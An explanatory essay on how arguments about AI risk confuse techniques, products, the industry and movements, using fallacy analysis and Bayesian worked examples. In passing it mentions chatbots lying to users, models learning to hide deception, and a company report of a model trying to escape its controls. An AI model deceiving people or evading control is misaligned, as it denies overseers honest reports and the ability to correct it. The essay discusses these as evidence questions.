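# How arguments about AI risk confuse techniques, products, companies and movements

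## What do people mean by "AI" when they argue about its risks?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name of a research field that began in the 1950s and of the computer systems that came out of it. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, the risks of AI have become an ordinary political issue. People argue over whether the systems work, whom they harm, how much power the companies behind them should have, and whether a future system could escape human control. These disputes are hard to follow, partly because people use "AI" to mean a way of building software, the products on sale, the companies that sell them, and sometimes a set of beliefs about the future.

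Someone who comments online that "AI is dangerous hype pushed by billionaires" is making several claims at once. "Hype" most naturally means that this method of building software cannot do what its promoters promise. Test results would help to check that, especially results on problems that were not in the systems' training data. "Dangerous" more likely refers to products already in use, for which the useful evidence is accident records, error rates in the hospitals or police stations that use them, and comparisons between people who used them and people who did not. "Pushed by billionaires" is about ownership and money, which securities filings, lobbying disclosures and contracts can settle but chatbot tests cannot. "Pushed" also hints that the billionaires are serving a creed, and checking that would require reading what they have written and seeing where their donations go.

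A speaker can call AI both "dangerous" and "hype" without contradiction if the two words apply to different things. A face-matching program that misidentifies people, for example, is dangerous in a police force because it works badly. But the speaker cannot then dismiss every other danger as hype, because people who fear future systems fear that the method will work too well.

Other sides in the debate make statements like this too. An opponent of regulation might say that AI safety laws are a doomsday cult's attempt to block cures for cancer. This complaint about a law combines a claim about a movement with a claim about medical software. Someone who fears catastrophe might say that because a chatbot lied to its user last week, AI will one day deceive everyone. That argument generalizes from one product to every system anyone will ever build.

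### Four targets

It helps to call the thing that a claim is about its *target*, and to keep four targets apart.

A *technique* is a method for building systems. In deep learning, for example, engineers feed examples through a network with many layers of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers slightly until the outputs improve. Another technique is large language model training, in which engineers train a neural network to predict text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and use tools.

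A *product* is a system as people buy and use it, with its interface, tools, settings and price. ChatGPT is a product, and so is Clearview AI's face search, which compares a photograph with billions of images the company has gathered from the internet.

The *industry* consists of the companies, investors, workers, data centres and lobbying involved in making and selling AI. In their 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders mention two parts that users seldom see: contractors in Kenya who did traumatic, low-paid work for OpenAI, and American companies that pressed European lawmakers to exempt their general-purpose systems from the strictest rules.

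An *ideology* is a shared set of beliefs and values that guides a movement. The word does not imply here that the beliefs are false. Effective altruism and accelerationism are the two ideologies that come up most often in arguments about AI.

A trained model is hard to classify as either a technique or a product, because the same model can run in a free chatbot and a paid programming tool, with different instructions and limits in each. When the chatbot fails, the fault may lie in the model or in what the company built around it.

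*Conflation* means drawing a conclusion about one target from a claim about another without stating the *linking premise* that connects them. For example, "This company lobbied against a safety bill, so its chatbot is unsafe" needs a premise such as "firms that resist safety rules also test their products less." That premise may well be true, and a researcher could look for evidence of it. The argument's only fault is that it leaves the premise out, so listeners can't check it.

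### The same trouble with an older word

Stephen Kline, a mechanical engineer who helped to found Stanford University's programme in science, technology and society, made a similar complaint about the word "technology" in a short paper of 1985, *What Is Technology?*. People used the word for objects, actions, processes, methods and systems, he observed, and also as a symbol of progress. He proposed to separate four uses, which the blog post *Philosophy of Technology* (2009) lists in brief:

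- hardware or artefacts, meaning anything that people manufacture
- the sociotechnical system of manufacture, meaning all the people, machines and resources that it takes to make the hardware
- knowledge, technique, know-how or methodology
- the sociotechnical system of use, meaning hardware and people in combination, doing what people could not do alone

"Car technology" can mean the car itself (hardware), the factory with its staff and suppliers (a system of manufacture), an engineer's understanding of combustion (know-how), or cars, drivers, roads, petrol stations and traffic police together (a system of use). Someone who says that car technology has ruined the city centre almost certainly means the system of use, so a better engine would not address the complaint.

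Three of Kline's uses correspond fairly well to technique, product and industry. The system of use has no exact counterpart among the four targets, but it is the reason for defining a product as a system in use, including its settings, rather than as software alone. Ideology is missing from his list, though his remark about progress as a symbol comes near it. Kline distinguished these uses while recognizing that they depend on one another. He pointed out that nobody would have a reason to manufacture hardware without a system for using it.

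The historian Leo Marx noticed that "technology" once named a field of study and only later came to mean the machines. "Artificial intelligence" has since made the same shift in much less time.

### From a proposal to an umbrella

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal. In early 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, approached the Rockefeller Foundation about paying for a summer seminar, according to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*. That August, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. The group would work from the conjecture that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

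So the name at first referred to a guess and a plan of work. McCarthy and his colleagues listed seven topics: better ways to program the computers of the day, making a computer use language, how a network of artificial neurons could form concepts, a theory of how long a calculation must take, machines that improve themselves, the forming of abstractions, and the part that randomness plays in creative thought. Some of these seem remote from today's arguments about AI, such as the theory of calculation, which now belongs to a separate branch of computer science. But self-improvement is now near the centre of the fear that people could lose control of AI.

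The linguist Emily Bender, one of the industry's best-known critics, sees the term "artificial intelligence" as salesmanship. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that McCarthy and his co-authors needed a label that would unite their different problems, appeal to a funder, and set their work apart from the neighbouring field that the mathematician Norbert Wiener called cybernetics. History of Data Science's *Dartmouth Summer Research Project* gives a more scholarly motive. The field of "thinking machines" then went by several names, and McCarthy had been disappointed that papers sent to a volume in the *Annals of Mathematics Studies* ignored the possibility that computers might have intelligence. Both accounts can be true, since people who apply for grants often believe in what they propose. This history is evidence about the founders' motives, but not about whether a chatbot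 in 2026 works or is safe.

The term has since come to cover a good deal more. Bender's list of things that people now call AI includes programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend films, match photographs of the same person and generate text or pictures. It also includes programs whose makers say they can spot a criminal from a photograph of a face. She concludes that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. People have also dropped and revived the label while the work continued. In the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew, researchers went on with translation, speech and image processing, often without calling it AI.

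Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor open their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by comparing "AI" to the word "vehicle" in an imaginary world that has no other word for bicycles, buses, trucks and spacecraft. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are bad for the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When rocketry advances, the press reports that vehicles have become faster, and customers ask their dealers when the new models will arrive. Fraudsters do well because buyers have no idea what a vehicle can do.

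Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep the word "AI", and they ask three questions, which Bender quotes, to decide what it should cover. Would a person need training or creative effort to do the task? Did a programmer specify the system's behaviour directly, or did it emerge indirectly, for example by learning from examples? Does the system make decisions with some autonomy and ability to adapt? Software that works out a tax bill passes the first test, because people train for years to do the same, but fails the second, because a programmer wrote down every step.

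The comparison with vehicles fits some kinds of AI better than others. A bicycle can't do an aeroplane's job, but a single large language model can now translate, write code, summarise documents and answer questions about photographs, tasks that each used to need a separate program. A finding about such a model may therefore apply to many uses, while a finding about a face-matching program will not. The comparison also illustrates only one of the two problems in arguments about AI. If the people in the imaginary world had the words "bicycle" and "truck", they would stop confusing bicycles with trucks, but they could still confuse trucks with the haulage business or with the opinions of people who love driving.

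### How a vague word damages an argument

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) ask what exactly protesters against AI oppose. They distinguish three ways in which "AI" lacks a settled meaning.

*Referential* indeterminacy means that people don't consistently use the word "AI" to pick out a single class of objects. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, which is an AI research institute in Montréal, not a data center. Posters at demonstrations show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for how much water chatbots use. Each poster may make a fair point, but a government that wanted to meet the protesters' demands would first have to ask which of these things they wanted it to stop.

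*Conceptual* indeterminacy is the lack of universally accepted criteria for what counts as AI. Legal definitions, for example, differ between countries. Lawmakers in South Korea and Kazakhstan tie their definitions to the imitation of human cognitive functions, while those in the European Union and the United States emphasise autonomy and the ability to generate predictions and decisions. A statistical program that ranks loan applicants without imitating human thought could meet the second kind of definition but not the first.

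*Ontological* indeterminacy concerns what exists, regardless of the criteria people use. Luccioni and LaCroix doubt that the things called AI share an underlying nature that makes them one kind of technology. For example, they compare a large language model with a small model that uses XGBoost, a method that adds together many simple decision trees. Doctors can use either to look for breast cancer in medical images, but the two have little in common internally and differ immensely in energy use and price.

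None of the three entails the others. Gardeners broadly agree on what makes a plant a weed, for example, but weeds are not a botanical kind. Similarly, a parliament could define AI by statute even if the things the definition covered had nothing else in common.

The word "AI" is vague, but it still conveys praise and blame. Luccioni and LaCroix call AI a thick concept, philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Someone who calls a program AI credits it with sophistication and perhaps a will of its own.

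A good example of the harm done by calling different technologies "AI" comes from climate policy. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2026 that the world would use much more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, and that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate modelling, materials science and wildlife monitoring are mainly small predictive ones, whereas the new data centres exist largely for language models. If they are right about the programs, Huang has used the benefits of one technology to justify the energy use of another. He could answer by showing that language models also help, but the question of whether they do doesn't come up when both technologies are called "AI".

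Their largest conclusion, that policy meant to govern AI must fail if "AI" names no unified class, is harder to accept. Legislators write workable rules for vehicles as different as bicycles and lorries by attaching different duties to different classes. Careful drafting can deal with a vague title. The pair also tie their semantic argument to a claim that alarm about AI is a moral panic that serves the companies. That claim needs evidence about motives and effects, which an analysis of a word cannot supply.

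Luccioni and LaCroix make the same slip themselves in places. In a passage on work, they cite a finding that programmers took 19% longer over their tasks with AI coding tools, but do not mention which tools or which programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the study by Joel Becker and colleagues that reported the finding, covers one generation of products and one kind of user, so it is weak evidence about the tools on sale at the end of 2026.

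### The military case

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) consider only systems that armed forces use or are developing, and ask what could go wrong with each. They reason that if even "military AI" turns out to be too broad a term for useful criticism, "AI" must be worse.

Clearview AI has offered its face search to Ukraine, which might use it to identify the dead or to check people at roadblocks. The obvious dangers are ethnic bias and false matches. Primer sells a program that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarises it. Hardly any of the concerns about face search apply to this program, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious because its makers trained it on too little of the dialect. Airbus has demonstrated automatic refuelling between aircraft in flight. Wood and colleagues mostly ask whether this works,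 though they also raise the risk to civilian planes nearby.

Lavender is at the far end. The Israeli army has used it in Gaza, according to reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts. It scores people on signs such as phone records, social connections and how often they move house, and ranks them as possible targets. Bias and error matter here too, but the gravest objection, which doesn't apply to a refuelling system, is that officers let a program decide who may die.

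Not all of these differences come from the software. Wood and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a system for analysing intelligence and a system for recommending targets can make the same mistakes equally often, with only the consequences differing. Their examples of language models also suggest that how a system is used matters. Ask Sage, which American officials use for office work, and iFinder, its counterpart in the German army, both write text for their users and so may make things up. GAMECHANGER, which the US Department of Defense built to search its own large body of policy, also relies on a language model, but it mostly finds documents and seldom composes text, so Wood and colleagues think it largely avoids this problem.

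This suggests a slightly less strict rule than theirs. They want people to avoid the word "AI" in debates as far as possible, because criticism of one system will not always transfer to another. Often it doesn't, but it does when it concerns something the two systems share. Invented facts are a risk in every product that lets a language model write unchecked, so someone who criticises Ask Sage for this has said something useful about iFinder as well.

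Using exact names helps distinguish one system from another, but it doesn't prevent people from confusing a system with its maker or its maker's beliefs. A critic who says "large language models" instead of "AI" can still argue that the models are useless because their promoters are greedy.

### Who is arguing

Four groups come up constantly in these disputes, and their names cause some confusion of their own.

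*AI safety* is research and advocacy aimed at preventing AI systems from causing severe harm, including loss of human control. Many people involved, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

*AI ethics* is research and advocacy focused on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and concentrated power. Well-known figures include Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, when she lost her post in a dispute over a paper on the risks of ever-larger language models.

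*Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it is a large funder of AI safety work. Some of its members are longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future and therefore count preventing extinction among their highest priorities.

*Accelerationism*, often written e/acc for "effective accelerationism", is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that attempts to slow it do harm. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the company Inflection AI, expressed a mild version of this view when he said the answer was "not to slow down technology but to accelerate it".

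The groups do not each correspond to one of the four targets. Effective altruism and accelerationism are ideologies, but their members argue with each other largely about techniques, namely how capable AI systems will become and how soon. People in AI ethics write mostly about products and the industry. Safety researchers write about techniques, and many of them work for the companies whose future systems they fear.

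Outsiders also sort the groups differently. Schneier and Sanders count three factions: doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The reformers are the AI ethics camp, and Schneier and Sanders side with them. The warriors argue from national security and competition. Hoffman's remark appears under warriors because accelerationists have no category of their own. Schneier and Sanders place Hinton, Bengio and the effective altruists among the doomsayers, but write that only some doomsayers take their ideas from effective altruism. A reader who misses that qualification could conclude that anyone who worries about losing control of AI belongs to a movement.

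## When does a fact about a company or a movement bear on a claim about the technology?

A fact about a company can be good evidence about what it sells. If a carmaker hides its crash test results, buyers have reason to worry about the car, because firms seldom hide good results. But the carmaker's donations to a political party are no evidence about the brakes, even if buyers dislike the party. People use both kinds of fact when they argue about AI, and logicians have long had names for the mistake of relying on the second kind.

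### Judging a claim by its origin

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Kevin Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study suggests that voters would reject her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If she had given up campaign donations to take it, people might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make the position right.

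People sometimes reject a claim about AI because of where it comes from, as in "Tech bosses profit from talk of superintelligence, so superintelligence is nonsense." They also accept claims for the same sort of reason, as in "She gave up a fortune in shares to warn us, so she must be right."

Klement thinks the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant to whether it is true. If someone believes that the cat is on the mat because she has just seen it there, close up and in daylight, the way she formed the belief is a reason to think it is probably true. Bad origins are less informative. Klement's example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. It is right about half the time, so learning that a friend relied on it is no reason to think the friend is wrong. It would be a reason only if the source were *anti-reliable*, meaning that it produces falsehoods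 more often than truths. Such sources are rare, but Klement suggests teenagers who are determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe as an example.

A critic who shows that AI executives are careless with the truth removes a reason to believe them. To conclude that the danger is unreal, the critic would have to show that executives tend to warn of dangers that do not exist, which is a much stronger claim.

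Remarks about motives are a proper reply to the common argument that AI must pose some real danger because so many leading researchers fear it. That argument assumes the best explanation of their fear is that they have noticed a real danger, so an opponent may offer other explanations, such as ambition, fashion or too much science fiction. As Klement points out, a better rival explanation of a belief defeats the argument from that belief but leaves open whether the belief is true. It would be a fallacy to make the same remark about ambition in reply to someone who had pointed to a test result.

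People seldom keep to this limit. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists the complaints that two loose camps make about each other. It calls them Ethics and Alignment, roughly AI ethics and AI safety, and stresses that both are stereotypes. Ethics critics object that people who fear extinction come from a narrow set of elite institutions and are mostly affluent white men. People in the Alignment camp have dismissed Ethics complaints as arguments about status. Some researchers, not all of them in the Alignment camp, argue that attacks on Alignment's ideology conflate distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

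Showing that an argument is fallacious doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Someone who argues that the danger of AI is fake because the bosses of AI companies are greedy has argued badly, but the danger may still be fake.

### When the source's word is the evidence

A source's character matters when listeners are taking its word for something. According to *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry on The Fallacy Files, a website about bad reasoning, a known liar's testimony deserves little credit, but the lying doesn't affect whether the liar's arguments are valid. A listener can check an argument step by step, but has to rely on a witness to have seen something and to report it honestly.

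The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose own studies put their factories' pollution within the legal limits. The studies serve the industrialists' interests but may still be sound. How much the interest matters depends on what they publish. If they publish the measurements, methods and sampling points, a sceptic can take new samples and check the results. If they publish only a reassuring summary, the sceptic has only their word, and it is fair to ask what they stand to gain.

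AI companies make some claims that outsiders can check and some that they can't. When a company releases a model, outsiders can test it, and the company's motives hardly matter to the result. When a company reports that an unreleased model tried to escape its controls during an internal test, outsiders can't repeat the test, so they have to decide whether to believe the report. Many documents contain reasoning that anyone can follow, based on observations that outsiders can't repeat.

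Most members of the public can't test claims about AI themselves, so they rely on somebody's word for nearly everything they believe about it. This makes it sensible for a newspaper reader to ask who is making a claim and who paid them, but much less so for a specialist who has the model and the data.

### How much a motive takes away

Made-up numbers can show how much to discount a warning when the speaker has a sales motive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain danger is serious, and then the chief executive of an AI company warns about it. Assume the warning helps sales because a product that might take over the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Whether company warnings really are a sales pitch is a separate question. The executive would give the warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were serious and 0.6 if it were not.

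Out of a hundred such dangers, 20 would be real, and the chief would warn about 18 of them. He would also warn about 48 of the 80 that are not real. Only 18 of his 66 warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise the listener's belief that a danger is real from 20% to about 27%.

If fear sold so well that he would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger was real, he would issue 18 correct warnings and 72 mistaken ones. Eighteen out of 90 is 20%, the listener's initial estimate, so his warning would not change it.

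An independent scientist might warn of a danger with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.1 if it were not. If 20 of 100 possible dangers were real, she would issue 12 correct warnings and 8 mistaken ones, so her warning should raise the belief that a danger is real from 20% to 60%.

The rule behind these sums is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

*odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)*

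A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. A warning multiplies those odds by the probability that the person would warn if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would warn if it were not. This ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, for the chief and 6 for the scientist. The scientist misses more real dangers than the chief does, but she raises so many fewer false alarms that her ratio is higher. If investors punished the chief for alarming people, and he therefore warned with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.05 if not, his ratio would also be 6, and his rare warnings would deserve as much weight as hers.

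A motive to sell weakens a company chief's warning as evidence of danger, and at worst makes it worthless as evidence. The warning would count *against* the danger only if he were more likely to give it when the danger was not real. Imagine a company whose lawyers hush up real defects, for fear of lawsuits, while its marketing department spreads stories about imaginary ones. If its chief warned with probability 0.3 when the danger was real and 0.6 when it was not, his warning should lower the estimated probability of danger from 20% to 11%. Some critics of the industry do seem to have a company like this in mind. It could exist, but the evidence for it would have to be something like internal documents about suppressed dangers, not just signs that the chief wants to make money.

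Learning that a speaker had a sales motive can also lower a listener's belief in a danger, if that belief rested on the speaker's testimony. Suppose she originally gave the danger a 6% chance, and raised it to 20% only because a company's chief executive warned of it and she thought he was four times as likely to give that warning if the danger was real. If she then learns that he would have said the same thing regardless, she should go back to 6%, because his warning was never evidence of the danger, but she has no reason to go lower.

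The same discount applies to reassuring claims. If an executive would call a product safe whether or not it was, the statement is not evidence of its safety. Likewise, an investor's prediction of enormous benefits is not evidence for them if the investor would have made it under any circumstances.

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have built a general account of fallacies on this kind of calculation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In their account, an argument's strength is a matter of degree and depends on its content, so two arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength. People who start from different probabilities can also reasonably disagree about how strong an argument is. For example, someone who puts the danger at 1% would reach only about 6% after hearing the independent scientist.

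### Witnesses who know each other

A second scientist with the same record, who reached her view independently, would raise the belief from 60% to 90%. Five such scientists would raise it above 99.9%. If the second scientist is only repeating what the first told her, the belief stays at 60%.

Real cases fall in between. Suppose the second scientist adopts her colleague's opinion half the time and forms her own the other half. Once the first has warned, the second will warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.55 if it is not. The ratio is now about 1.5 instead of 6, so the belief rises from 60% to only about 69%. Her warning is about as informative as that of the chief executive with something to sell, even though she is honest and thinks for herself half the time.

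Agreement among people from one social circle is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers, because they read the same papers, go to the same conferences, take money from the same funders and hear the same arguments first. The complaint that people who fear extinction are too much alike is strongest on this point. Their similarity is a good reason not to count the signatures on an open letter as if each signer had reached the conclusion independently, but it is not evidence against the danger.

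Agreement among people who mostly cite one another is weak evidence for a claim, and this applies equally to critics. But shared opinion isn't always suspicious, since astronomers agree largely because they observe the same sky. In that case the shared evidence is what matters, and the number of people who share it adds little. Agreement between people who normally disagree is worth more, because it is less likely that one group talked itself into the idea.

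### Parts and wholes

Two targets can also be connected because one is part of the other. A model is part of a product, a company is part of an industry, and a member is part of a movement. The fallacy of *composition* is wrongly assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole, and the fallacy of *division* is the reverse. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, every member of a team of investigators may be an excellent researcher, yet the team may be poor because its members can't work together. An excellent team may also include an administrator who does no research.

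A single question to a chatbot may use very little electricity, but defenders of the AI industry commit the fallacy of composition if they conclude from this that the industry uses little. Critics commit the fallacy of division if they conclude from the industry's total use that one student's question is wasteful. The sincerity of a company's employees doesn't establish the sincerity of the company either. Its safety researchers may all mean what they say, while the company, which also answers to investors, releases a model before they have finished testing it.

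Some properties pass from parts to wholes. If every lorry in a fleet runs on diesel, so does the fleet. Safety doesn't pass in this way, because it depends on how the parts work together. A model that gives dangerous instructions in a laboratory may do no harm in a product that filters its answers. If a company connects a model to email accounts and a payment system, it may cause serious damage even though it was harmless in a chat window.

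### Supplying the missing premise

Despite these fallacies, it can still be reasonable to argue from one target to another. Such an argument needs a linking premise, and it helps to state that premise and check whether it is true. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division*, apply a similar rule to reasonable discussion in general: an argument should be valid, or become valid once the premises the speaker left out are stated. Taken literally, the rule is too easy to satisfy, since anyone can patch any argument by adding "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". The added premise has to be one that a person could believe for reasons other than wanting the conclusion.

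Some people argue that because AI companies trained their models on writers' work without permission, the models can only copy. This uses a fact about the industry's conduct to support a claim about what a technique can do. The inference depends on the premise that a system can do nothing with its training text except reproduce it. People can test this premise by comparing a model's output with the text and by giving the model problems that don't appear there. The writers' complaint doesn't depend on the result, because taking their work could be wrong even if the models were highly original.

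To argue from one lying chatbot to an AI that deceives everyone, one must assume that whatever caused the lie will persist or grow as systems become more capable. Relevant evidence would include whether other companies' models also lie, whether more capable models lie more, and whether further training stops the lying or only teaches the model to hide it.

Opponents of regulation sometimes argue that a bill would do no good because believers in an AI apocalypse wrote it. This argument depends on the unstated premise that the bill is useful only if their forecasts are right, which a reader can check by going through the bill clause by clause. A duty to report serious accidents would be useful even if no AI system ever threatened humanity, but the case for banning the training of models above a certain size depends much more on the forecast.

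### What experts disagree about

People might still disagree about AI if they stopped making these mistakes, and *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) offers some evidence on this. The study uses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often run two or three hours and include many leading AI researchers and executives as guests. The first version came out in December 2025, and a revised version, published in September 2026, covers episodes 1 to 493.

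Three language models did most of the work. Two of them separately broke each guest's opinion into a conclusion and the premises that led to it, and the third compared the results and settled on a final version. The models sorted the premises into five types:

- factual, about how things are or were
- forecast, about what will happen
- causal, about what brings about or prevents what
- definitional, about what a word covers
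- evaluative, about what is good or bad

They also added premises that a guest had left unstated but that the argument depended on. The revised version contains 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and 76% of them rest on at least one unstated premise.

The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic. For each pair, the models listed the points of conflict and traced them back to their *roots*, the conflicts that did not follow from any earlier one. The revised version does this for existential risk, jobs, and AI's effect on human relationships.

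| Type of premise at the root | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecast | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Factual | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Evaluative | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Definitional | 4% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Pairs compared | 7,477 | 833 | 255 |

On existential risk, about two thirds of the roots of disagreement were causal premises or forecasts. Factual premises were the most common type in the arguments, at 39% of all premises, but made up only 19% of the roots. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about how things work and what will happen next, and seldom disputed the facts, whether or not both sides cited the same ones.

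Even 19% probably overstates the disagreement about present facts. One pair in the first version was Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who thinks the fears are implausible, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is likely. LeCun thinks people can control AI's behaviour through design, while Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, is fundamentally impossible. The models identified this as the source of their dispute and labelled it a factual disagreement, although no superintelligence exists to examine.

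The 7,477 pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because many of them overlap. They come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so one guest's peculiar argument can appear in dozens of pairs. In the revised version, Truong and colleagues account for this with a resampling method that treats overlapping pairs as dependent.

The results also depend on how the models sort the premises. In the first version, which drew on fewer episodes, definitional premises made up 17% of the roots on existential risk and evaluative premises 1%. In the revised version, the figures are 4% and 11%. Causal premises and forecasts led in both versions, but the figures for the smaller categories are not safe to rely on.

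These results imply that LeCun and Yampolskiy would still disagree about whether people can control a superintelligence even if they sorted every claim by its target. Bristow and colleagues reach a similar view by a different route. They suggest that a root difference between the Ethics and Alignment camps is how likely each thinks AI is to escape human control, and that quarrels about urgency, money and good faith follow from it. On this account, the disagreement causes some of the attacks on motives, because a person who is sure that a danger is negligible will naturally wonder why anyone claims to fear it.

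The study is a poor way to count conflations, however, because the models reconstruct each argument as if the speaker were trying to be coherent. If a guest jumped from a company's greed to the weakness of its technology, the models would supply a linking premise and record a coherent argument. The 76% figure doesn't count conflations either, because many unstated premises are harmless. In the first version, speakers left unstated more than nine in ten evaluative premises, such as the premise that human extinction would be bad, which no listener needs to hear. They also left about half of the causal premises unstated, and those are the ones worth asking about.

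The choice of podcast also limits the result. Its guests had hours to explain themselves to an interviewer who pressed them for reasons, unlike people quarrelling on social media. The podcast also hardly covers AI ethics. Of the 3,215 topic labels on conclusions in the revised version, 209 are for existential risk and 50 are for bias, fairness and discrimination. So the study provides little evidence about the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, in which people attack each other's motives most freely. Bristow and colleagues think that values also divide those two camps, with one trying to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other putting the worst-off first.

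Conflation may also harm listeners more than guests. A guest who has worked on AI for twenty years can form a view of how training shapes a system's behaviour, but most listeners have to rely on the view of someone they trust. A listener who picks an expert for the wrong reasons adopts that expert's forecasts too.

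## Do the limits of language models show that the danger is exaggerated?

Experts who think the danger is exaggerated often argue that language models can't understand what they write, can't plan ahead, or don't want anything. These are claims about a technique. They are evidence against the danger only if a system would need the missing ability to do serious harm, and these experts seldom argue that it would. Some critics of the industry use the same limits to argue that AI is *more* dangerous than its makers admit.

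### The parrot paper

The best-known account of these limits is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They called a language model "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". They argued that it learns which words tend to occur together but has no access to what the words mean, so it resembles a parrot that picks its phrases partly by chance ("stochastic" means random).

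Several of the dangers listed in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" follow from language models' lack of understanding, because readers naturally assume that somebody meant the words in front of them. One of its examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The paper also warns that models trained on internet text will absorb the views of the people who write most of it. It lists energy use as another danger, citing an estimate that developing one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

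Before the paper appeared, Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She replied with conditions for staying. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper left out too much relevant work, including research on making models more efficient. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest. Two months later Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru and had signed the paper "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

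Many people first heard of the paper through this quarrel, and so as a story about a company. Google's treatment of Gebru is evidence about the company, but not about whether language models grasp meaning. A firm that parts with a researcher over a critical paper may be holding back other critical findings, so outsiders have reason to discount the reassuring ones it publishes. For example, Google engineers led by David Patterson later calculated that the 284-tonne estimate was 88 times too high, but their correction relied partly on details of Google's own computers and data centres, which outsiders mostly had to take on trust.

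"Stochastic parrot" has since become shorthand for the opinion that a language model only repeats things and therefore can't threaten anyone much. Bender does reject the talk of extinction. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May 2026 episode of her podcast with Alex Hanna (Bender and Hanna, 2026), mocks a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. But the stochastic parrots paper gives little support for concluding that a model that only repeats things can't do much harm. The arrested man was harmed because the software did not understand him, and someone who thinks larger harms are different would have to explain why those require understanding.

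### LeCun and the dead end

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. He ran Meta's AI laboratory for twelve years, then left and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun thinks language models handle sequences of symbols well but will never reach real intelligence.

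LeCun's reason is that language models lack a *world model*, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of an action. Someone about to pull the bottom plate from a tall stack can foresee the crash and choose differently. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that a system with such a model could use it to plan, and that engineers would have to train it on video, sound and scientific data as well as text.

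Suppose he is right. It would follow that language models will not become superintelligent, but not that AI won't, because LeCun himself is trying to build the kind of system that he thinks could go further. If AMI Labs succeeds, the missing world model will no longer be a reason for calm. The argument about dead ends is also an old one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, recorded the claim that current methods may not scale up, and answered that safety researchers would need the extra time anyway. (They sorted the sceptics "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which rather assumes the result.)

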